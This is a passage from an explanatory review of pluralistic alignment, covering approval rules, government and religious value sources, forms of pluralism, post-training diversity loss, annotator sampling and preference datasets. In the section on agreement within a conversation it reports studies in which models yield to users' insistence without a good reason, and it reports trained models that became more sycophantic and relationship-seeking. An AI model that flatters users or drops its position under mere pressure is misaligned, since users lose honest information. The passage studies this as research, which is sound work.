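Refusing has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer. The rule selects that answer, which a developer could then use as a demonstration or as the preferred response in preference data.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States and 20 issues. They collected 200 real questions from Reddit, many of them angry or one-sided, and generated eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of five different models. Another model wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and an answer that gave each side a paragraph. People rated whether an answer deserved approval, on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The two-paragraph answers earned mild approval from both sides, averaging 0.68 among people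 on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. They won under the rule on 60% of the issues. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who agreed with them and below 0.5 with those who didn't.

Balanced answers did worse on some issues. On abortion, approval among people on the conservative side was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who thinks a question involves a grave wrong will see an even-handed answer to it as a mistake.

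The rule fails more seriously when it is applied to the 30% who want to exclude the minority. Consider two answers, again with invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters of exclusion (30%) | Majority-group opponents (60%) | Minority (10%) | All opponents (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both positions as respectable | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Defends equal rights and accurately describes the opposing view | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

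With two sides, the gap is 0.01 for the first answer and 0.56 for the second, so the rule selects the first, which the minority overwhelmingly rejects. The minority's score barely affects the average for everyone who opposes exclusion. If the minority counts as its own side, and the developer picks the answer with the higher score from its least satisfied side, the second answer wins by 0.25 to 0.10. Stray and colleagues allow for both changes, but the rule doesn't specify when to make them.

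They expect the criticism that equal treatment can reproduce an unequal society. They reply in part that the rule often protects minorities because it gives a small side as much weight as a large one, in this case the 30% as much as the 70%. They also argue that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself, which is a serious reason to let a model explain that faction's view accurately. They would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence. Maximum equal approval can't determine which sides belong in the debate, but it is a good way to choose between answers once someone has decided that.

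### Rules set by governments

Some governments have set their own rules on which views count as legitimate. In July 2025 the White House issued the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that US federal agencies buy. It tells developers not to build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* summarises the guidance's two principles. Truth-seeking means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and ideological neutrality means that models should be nonpartisan tools. According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies had responded by May 2026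 by tuning their models against various neutrality tests, without rigorously defining "neutral", "balance" or "bias".

China's interim measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, specify the permitted values. They require providers that offer services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also require providers to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief and sex, when they select training data. A technical standard issued in 2024 told providers to check each source before collecting data from it and to reject it if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful as Chinese rules define those terms.

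The American order applies to government purchases, so a company can still sell a different model to everyone else, while the Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public. The order is also presented as favouring no ideology, which is hard to reconcile with singling one out. Many supporters of diversity programmes think equal opportunity requires them, and their opponents think the programmes violate it, so a rule that classes one position as dogma takes a side in a reasonable disagreement. The Chinese measures explicitly impose particular values. Their ban on ethnic discrimination would count against the 30% view, but their political limits can also exclude the views of people who want a different system of government and would treat everyone as equals under it.

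Gabriel considers letting each society align AI with its own principles of justice, provided those principles have the right kind of support. This would avoid imposing foreign values, but Gabriel doesn't think that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there. Popularity isn't enough either, since some oppressive practices are popular. A developer can learn what is legal in a market from the government's rules, but still has to ask whether the people who live under those rules could, as equals, accept them.

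### Religious traditions as a source

Some AI companies have turned to religious traditions for moral guidance, the Associated Press reported in *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic said in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its co-founder Chris Olah told an audience at the Vatican, "These are not questions a lab can answer". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view".

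Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, warns in the report against treating religion as a rule book. That idea comes from religions centred on scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Followers of many traditions don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, and believers everywhere live their religion in ways that are "messy, practical, ad hoc". A company that extracts moral principles from each religion may therefore favour some traditions and distort others. The consultations may be better than this suggests, since Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion.

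Keane's warning matters for data because written rules are easy to collect. If a developer asks each tradition for ten principles, followers of a religion with written law can supply them at once, while followers of one learned through ritual and family life will have to invent a list. Both religions then look like rival codes of ethics. Asking believers to work through particular cases, explaining whom they would consult and what they would do, might lose less of each tradition.

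Averaging conflicting values can produce a position that nobody holds. If one religion forbids pork, another forbids beef and a third forbids neither, no average of the three is a diet that anyone follows for religious reasons. An overlapping consensus would leave each rule as it is and consist of something that all three communities can support, such as everyone's freedom to keep their own rules. Each community can support that freedom for its own reasons, as the Second Vatican Council did when it defended religious freedom on Catholic grounds. If a dataset recorded only the shared conclusion, a model trained on it might tell a Catholic that religious freedom matters for reasons that no Catholic had given.

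## Three ways to represent several views

A developer who has decided which views count as legitimate still has to decide how a model should present them. The model could put all of them in one answer (Overton pluralism), give whichever one the user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give different ones at different times in proportion to their support (distributional pluralism). These names come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024).

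Under Overton pluralism, one response contains every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. This test is looser than Rawls's, because a popular view can pass even if it doesn't respect people's equal standing. Developers can add restrictions.

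Under steerable pluralism, when someone specifies a perspective, the model must answer consistently with it. The perspective can be a value, a school of thought or a group's outlook.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some population gives it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

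where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, P_H is the share of people who give that answer, and g is the group of people that the model should match.

### One question and three kinds of training example

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access. A developer could turn this into training data as follows.

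| Form | Prompt | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Should the city expand its car-free streets? | "Some residents want a broad expansion, for cleaner air and safer walking. Some would expand but exempt groups such as disabled drivers. Others would keep the current access, because they need their cars or worry about local shops." |
| Steerable | The same question, with the instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first | "Expand them, but let disabled drivers and door-to-door transport through, because some people can't walk from the edge of the zone." |
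| Distributional | The same question in ten separate examples | Five answers argue for a broad expansion, three for an expansion with exemptions and two for the current access |

If the steerable examples included only the request about mobility, the model could learn to favour exemptions whatever the user asked for. The developer therefore also needs answers for someone who puts clean air first and for someone who drives for a living. The distributional examples work like soft labels, pushing the model towards the shares in the data, here 50%, 30% and 20%.

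### Meeting one form without another

A model that always gives the Overton answer shows every user all three views. But no resident in the survey gave that answer, so the model fails completely at imitating how the city's residents answered. It may also list all three views when a user asks for one.

A model that gives single-view answers in the proportions 50/30/20 matches the city's split of views, but half of its users hear only the case for a broad expansion and nobody hears all three views. A model can also take any perspective it is told to and still argue for a broad expansion whenever it gets no instruction. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to meet both the Overton and distributional standards, and they recommend different forms for different uses. For example, Overton answers suit someone who wants advice, while a researcher piloting a survey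 needs the distribution.

A model can also succeed only partly at one form. For Overton answers, Wu and Bodhwani separate coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, from validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. An answer that lists the city's three views and two that nobody holds has coverage 1 and validity 0.6. For distributions, a common measure is total variation distance, ½ Σ |P_H(y) − P_M(y)|. If a group splits 70/20/10 and the model answers 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer one person in ten would give.

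### Whose judgments define success

A developer who has chosen a form still has to choose which people make up the group g. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age band. One survey can supply data for all three, but each gives the model a different target.

In one example, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% of people choose option A, and in the second 20% do. The model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second.

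| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance for each group is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, but the errors cancel out in the total. If the groups were drivers and people without cars, a planner could use this model to estimate the city's overall opinion perfectly and still be badly wrong about what drivers want. The numbers illustrate what is possible, and Wu and Bodhwani don't present them as a finding about real models.

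Checking smaller groups would expose this error, but only if the survey includes enough people from each group. If 20% of 1,000 respondents choose an option, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. In a subgroup of 25 it is 8 points, so a model's estimate could be far from the measured share and still match the group's true share. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that produces differences there is reproducing stereotypes.

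The review covered 70 works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a measured group of people to judge it by. Some of those 29 fall into several categories, so the table has 38 entries.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

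The empty steerable cell partly reflects the coding rules, because a request for a perspective usually names something narrower than a whole population. The two empty Overton cells are a more serious gap. A list of views that looks complete to a national sample may leave out one that matters mainly to wheelchair users, and none of the 29 works would detect this. Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views each considers relevant or defensible. The counts cover only the works they found under their criteria, so other researchers may have studied these combinations.

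### How much of the range models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the views held across the United States appear in a model's answer. Its 1,208 participants each wrote down their opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their views. The paper grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

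The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, each covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. Even if a developer had combined all eight models' answers to each question, they would have covered only 69% of the views.

This score gives a rare view the same weight as a common one. On gun control, the participants held six distinct views. An answer that covered only the largest (61% of people) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its share of supporters, the same answer would score 0.66. Weighting avoids penalising a model for leaving out a view that hardly anyone holds, but it also makes the penalty for leaving out a minority's view small.

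The score depends on what people think representation means. A resident who wants to keep car access might find that view in the three-part answer and still feel that the answer as a whole doesn't represent them. For this reason, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) changed the benchmark's automated judge to check whether the answer includes a perspective rather than whether one person would feel represented.

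### Whether post-training narrows the range

Ordinary post-training is likely to favour one view, and a slight preference among annotators can be enough to nearly eliminate the other. Suppose a reward model scores every answer for a broad expansion Δ higher than every answer against it. Standard reward training multiplies the odds of an answer in favour by e^(βΔ), where β measures how freely training can move the model away from its starting point. If the model starts at 50/50 and βΔ is 2, 88% of its answers will favour the expansion. If βΔ is 5, more than 99% will.

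Sorensen, Moore and colleagues compared models' answers with people's survey answers, both before and after post-training. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The distance also rose in almost every other comparison.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 through its training stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In a line of models fine-tuned on reasoning examples from two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of this diversity across 15 tasks. By the end of training, diversity on questions about values had fallen by 78%. A second line, whose data came from more sources, lost less diversity in fine-tuning and more in preference training.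 Both lines kept little more than a third of their original diversity. Switching off the reasoning step did not restore it.

Some of this loss is an improvement. Part of the variety on mathematics and coding tasks came from wrong answers, and the post-trained models wrote better stories than the base model (the model before post-training) in over 97% of comparisons. The measure also tracks similarity in meaning, not agreement, and the reasoning models still contradicted themselves across answers to questions about values.

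Post-training has also made models worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used records of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and found that base models predicted the participants' responses better than post-trained models did in almost every comparison. The differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for models trained to follow instructions, but they grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over four generations of Qwen models.

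*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) provides the best counter-evidence. Lake and colleagues gave 434 contested yes-or-no questions to a small Llama 2 model before and after post-training. The base model mostly argued for one side, and its answers varied between attempts. The post-trained model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently. Its longer answers also contained most of the useful information spread across several of the base model's answers.

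These findings are compatible. If a model gave the three-part answer about car-free streets every time, Karouzos and colleagues would consider it collapsed, while Lake and colleagues would consider it improved. Post-training can therefore reduce distributional pluralism while increasing Overton pluralism, which may be a good trade for someone seeking advice. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that post-trained models still leave out most views.

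Narrowing would also matter less if users could still ask for the missing views. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training three models to take one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to, and by the end one almost never did. Mostly, they could no longer identify which answer matched the other side. A little extra training on identifying the matching answers brought both abilities back above 90% in the worst-affected model and left its default side largely unchanged.

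This experiment deliberately used one-sided training data, unlike commercial post-training, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to commercial models. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with a strong default will set that default aside when asked.

### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) responded to narrowing with post-training data that combines more than 40 sources into over 90 tasks with no single right answer. Some tasks contain one person's answers to a series of survey questions, others contain a set of interchangeable texts such as poems, and others contain random draws from a known distribution.

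Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by many examples in random order. The model has to predict each output in turn, and only these predictions count towards the training error. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, in realistic proportions. It can then use the outputs it has seen to predict the next one. If a person has answered four questions like a committed environmentalist, for example, the model should change its prediction for the fifth. One in five sequences omits the description, so the model has to rely on the examples alone.

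They applied the method to base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and compared the resulting models with the original base models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions on new datasets.

- *Matching a distribution.* The new models came closer to the target than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, did equally well in 10 and worse in one. On a set of international opinion questions, Gemma's divergence from people's answers was 0.077 with Spectrum Tuning, 0.094 in the base model and 0.270 after ordinary instruction tuning.
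- *Adapting to examples.* On multiple-choice tasks, accuracy was higher than the base model's in three comparisons, equal in ten and lower in two. Ordinary instruction tuning had reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.
- *Covering the possible answers.* The researchers asked each model for 100 answers to tasks with many valid ones. Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers on average, compared with 6.2 for the better of its two alternatives.

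The method therefore reverses much of the damage from instruction tuning, although a base model already did well on the first two measures. The new models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on general tasks, and they often fail to meet requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer may conflict so much with giving a faithful spread of answers that developers will need separate models. They also didn't train for Overton answers, so a Spectrum-Tuned model might match the city's 50/30/20 split without ever mentioning two views in the same answer.

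Dierking and colleagues keep ordinary reward training but add a target for the mix of views. If reward training alone would give view s the share p(s), and the developer wants q(s), the best compromise gives it a share proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). Suppose reward training would produce 90/8/2 on car-free streets and the target is 50/30/20. With α at 0.5 the result is about 75/17/7, and with α at 0.9 it is about 56/28/17. Within each view, the model keeps the answers that the reward model scores highly. In two preliminary experiments, training of this kind moved the mix closer to its target. The developer still has to choose and defend q, which is a target distribution like any other.

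### False balance, echoes and majority prejudice

An Overton answer can make a weak position look as strong as its rivals, as when a news report gives a climate scientist and a climate-change denier equal time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance and propose that the answer state how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that models do this badly. The proposal works if the answer keeps support and certainty separate. A poll can show that 20% of residents want to keep car access, but not whether shops will lose customers without it. Reporting the shares is usually enough when the disagreement is about values, but a factual claim also needs the evidence for and against it.

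One objection to steerable models is that they tell people whatever they want to hear. Someone could request only arguments for their own side, or ask for a hateful perspective. Defenders reply that developers can make models refuse some perspectives, and that models need to offer the others to serve people with different values. Dierking and colleagues give the example of a vegan who needs recipes without animal products, whatever the model suggests by default. This defense is convincing when the user has asked for a perspective, but much less so when the model infers one from a few hints and adopts it without telling the user.

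A steered answer can also misrepresent the people it is supposed to reflect. When Binz and colleagues added details such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt, their models predicted that person's behaviour hardly any better. Examples of a group's opinions may work better than demographic details. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a model fill in a country's likely survey answers so that they were consistent with each other, and used these as examples in the prompt. The model then predicted the country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with examples from the real survey. But the benefit varied by country, which the average does not show. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for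 Brazil.

Distributional models repeat prejudice in proportion to its popularity. If 30% of a country would take the vote away from an ethnic minority, a faithful model recommends this in three answers out of ten. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest first removing views that fall outside a window of reasonableness. The model would then support equal rights in every answer. Filtering suits a model that gives advice but not one that forecasts votes, so the objection rules out only the use of raw opinion shares to advise people.

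Distributional pluralism also requires knowing what share of people hold each view, and nobody has surveyed people on most questions that users ask. As a partial solution for open-ended writing, *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes collecting a sample of human responses and checking which parts of their range a model's outputs cover.

### Agreement within a single conversation

Suppose 100 residents tell a model what they think about car-free streets, and the model agrees with each of them. It gives 50 answers in favor of a broad expansion, 30 in favor of exemptions and 20 in favor of keeping the current access. These answers exactly match the distribution of residents' views, both overall and within any group, such as drivers or pensioners, but the model has shown each resident only their own view.

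Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism fails in practice when a model represents many views across its users but only one in each conversation. This can happen because people who compare answers sometimes prefer a well-written one that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. The researchers think a pluralistic conversation requires a model to present its view as one among several, to point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change its position only for a reason.

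They tested two older models with conversations in which a user states a contested opinion, receives an answer and then insists without giving a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's opinion in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. The annotators found a good reason for the change in only 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts and 11.2% of GPT-4o's. The models kept their position most often when someone could check the claim, and changed it most often on personal and professional matters.

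Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. They wrote the conversations themselves, every user applied pressure, and the annotators' idea of a good reason is open to dispute. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support. It compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit discussions and found that models covered fewer of these opinions when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the missing opinions aren't a fair sample of the public's, but that doesn't explain why coverage fell.

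The argument is a stronger objection to distributional pluralism than to the Overton form, because a model that gave all reasonable views in every answer would pass this test too. But developers usually check only the first answer, before the user has pushed back, and training data made up of single questions and answers also leaves out later turns. A developer could add conversations in which a resident says twice that the streets should stay open to cars, and the model helps them make their case without dropping the other residents' reasons.

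## Whose judgments are collected, and between which answers

A developer can train a model to present residents' views on car-free streets only if the data contains those views. With preference data, a view can be left out either when the developer selects the annotators or when the developer selects the candidate responses they compare.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If none of the annotators are religious, the religious reply will probably lose most of its comparisons. But even a perfect cross-section of the public doesn't help if all the candidate replies are secular. Religious annotators then pick the secular reply they dislike least, and the data records it as their preference.

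### Sampling people

The simplest approach is to give everyone in a population the same chance of selection, so that each group's share of the sample is close to its share of the population. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of a country, and a developer recruits 1,000 people this way. About 50 of them will belong to the minority. If a share p of the n people sampled from a group prefer answer A, the standard error of that share is

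√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the margin of error is about twice that. When p is near one half, the margin is 3 percentage points for the 950 people in the majority and 14 points for the 50 in the minority. If 60% of those 50 prefer answer A, the true figure for the minority could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Pew Research Center gives Muslims and Korean Americans as examples of groups too small for reliable estimates in a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

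The developer can instead oversample the minority, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give. To describe the whole country, the developer then weights each person's answer by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Pew Research Center explains that this brings an oversampled group back in line with its actual share. In this invented example, the developer recruits 300 people from the minority and 700 from the majority:

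| | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the country | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| People recruited | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Prefer answer A to answer B | 240 (80%) | 280 (40%) | 520 (52%) |
| Weight of each person | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36 | |
| Prefer A after weighting | 40 | 380 | 420 (42%) |

Answer A wins the raw count with 52% but loses after weighting, with 42%. Oversampling cuts the margin of error for the minority from 14 points to about 6, and raises it for the whole country only from 3.1 to 3.5 points.

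Weighting makes the national estimate accurate, but it also reduces the influence of the 300 people from the minority to that of 50. A developer who trains one model on the weighted comparisons will therefore favour answer B, much as if they had never oversampled. The minority benefits from oversampling only if the developer also uses the minority's results separately, for instance to train a model that can answer from the minority's perspective or to check how many of its members dislike the finished model. Leaving out the weights would give the minority 30% of the influence, but the developer would then have to defend choosing a different target distribution.

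Weights are less useful when too few people from a group take part. If only ten of the 1,000 participants belong to the minority, each gets a weight of 5, so one careless answer counts five times. And if none of the ten holds a view that is common in the minority, weighting cannot add that view to the data.

### What "representative" promises

Researchers usually call a sample representative when it matches the population on a list of characteristics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. Such a sample can still differ from the population on characteristics that aren't on the list, for example by containing too many graduates or too few conservatives. People who do paid online tasks may also differ from the rest of the population in ways that nobody measured.

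For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, an influential collection of preference data, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. They aimed for 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they ran 33 country studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial subject, and scored answers from up to four of 21 language models. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every score to a profile of the person who gave it. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

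Kirk and colleagues used the scores to simulate one group picking a model for everybody. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 people, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. In the American data, 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the population than 100 people from the representative sample. When 100 White people chose, the average rating across the population was slightly better than with the representative group, but people who weren't White were worse off.

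No matter whose judgments were collected, the resulting model would not have suited everyone. American participants chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer.

### Candidate responses that express the same values

Candidate responses limit what a model can learn because preference training uses only the differences between them. Suppose a reward model scores a reply as r = w × f + s, where f is 1 if the reply draws on religious faith and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much people value this, and s covers everything else. When an annotator compares replies A and B, training depends on

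r(A) − r(B) = w × (f(A) − f(B)) + s(A) − s(B)

If both replies are secular, f(A) and f(B) are both 0 and w drops out. A million such comparisons would teach the model a lot about tone and length and nothing about w. (Near-duplicate candidates can also distort the scores a reward model learns, which is a separate problem.)

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on one prompt, with some randomness in its word choice. To find out whether this gives people a real choice, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding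 toast, and chose one of four answers to each, in their own language.

Zhang and colleagues chose three of the four answers to differ in values. For most prompts, they used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions. One answer was at each end of the chosen dimension, and the third was in the middle. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary answer. Llama is an open model from Meta, where most of the researchers work.

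The researchers scored each choice as 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 for the middle and 0 for the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. People differed widely within every country, but the five countries looked much alike on these prompts, even though the same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and mostly unpolitical. For requests like these, sampling well within each country may do more to capture differences in values than adding more countries to a dataset.

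The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the middle one from the survey. In English, almost all the models' scores fell at the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the models' lowest scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

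The 41% figure probably overstates how badly the models serve people. It excludes the times participants chose the ordinary Llama answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States and 35% to 53% of the time elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the Llama answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given people two options at one end and one at the other. That is a good reason for measuring values this way, but it means the figure doesn't show that 59% of people are dissatisfied with what models write. When the Llama answer was included, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

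### Asking one model for four different answers

If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p on each run, the chance of at least one such answer in four independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. When p is 4%, that chance is about 15%, and raising it to 60% would take 23 runs. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. Making word choice more random did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

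Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by prompting one model to write all the answers together: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The prompt doesn't name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

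One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four ordinary answers all began with "Of course!" and included a question about what was on the user's mind. When it had to write four different answers, one was an offer to talk through the task, another was a warning that chatting might be a way to delay it further, and a third was a remark that life isn't all about productivity. Someone who values discipline and someone who values rest would choose differently from this second set.

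To test whether this helps training, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first had four ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o replaced the annotators, picking the answer in each set that best fitted a given value. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

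The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a reward model.

| Value to learn | Ordinary answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
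| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using answers from 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models tend to express the same values. The deliberately different answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of two Llama models, four training methods and four values. The exception was teaching survival values to the smaller Llama model with ten examples in its prompt. Some of the gains were small, especially for secular-rational values, which the original models already expressed.

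These experiments depend heavily on GPT-4o, which both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether training can pick up the judge's preferences at all, which doesn't require the judge to be right about values. This defends their negative result well, since training on ordinary candidate answers failed to instil even a preference that the grader shared. It gives weaker support to the claim that the new method helps real people, because nobody with traditional values compared the trained models.

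The researchers also acknowledge that they showed an improvement on only two dimensions of value, both chosen in advance. The method may help less with other disagreements, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. It also relies on how one model represents diverse values. If that model writes religious replies that religious people find shallow, annotators may reject them for that reason, and the data will suggest that few people want a religious reply.

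The results may also help explain a finding from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that brought back 530 of PRISM's original participants after two years to talk with four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM scores to the generic model it started from. A version that adapted to each person's own earlier scores did only slightly better. One possible reason is that PRISM's candidate responses were too similar in values to reveal much about how people differ, so training mostly picked up what people have in common. This includes a liking for flattery. Both trained models were more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Recruiting a more diverse group would not necessarily prevent this.

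### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then collected a large preference dataset, Community Alignment, with human annotators from the same five countries. On the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose between three deliberately different answers and one ordinary answer, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. On later turns, all four answers were deliberately different.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
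|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

The prompts with ten or more annotators show how opinion splits on a single question, which isn't possible when each person writes their own prompt. Annotators also gave their reasons in 44% of comparisons, which helps separate differences in values from mistakes.

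The researchers wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but recruiting them was difficult even with pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. France, Italy and India publish little or no official data on ethnicity, so the researchers used substitutes such as immigration status or language. All annotators needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English.

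After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the target for their country. They call this subset "balanced" but warn against treating it as fully representative. Of the 350 Americans in it, for example, more than three quarters had completed college or other post-secondary education, and about 34% described themselves as left-leaning and 15% as right-leaning. A developer who used this subset to decide how a model should discuss gun control would have close to the target proportions of men and women, but more than twice as many people on the left as on the right.

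### Comparing annotators, rating scales and treatments of disagreement

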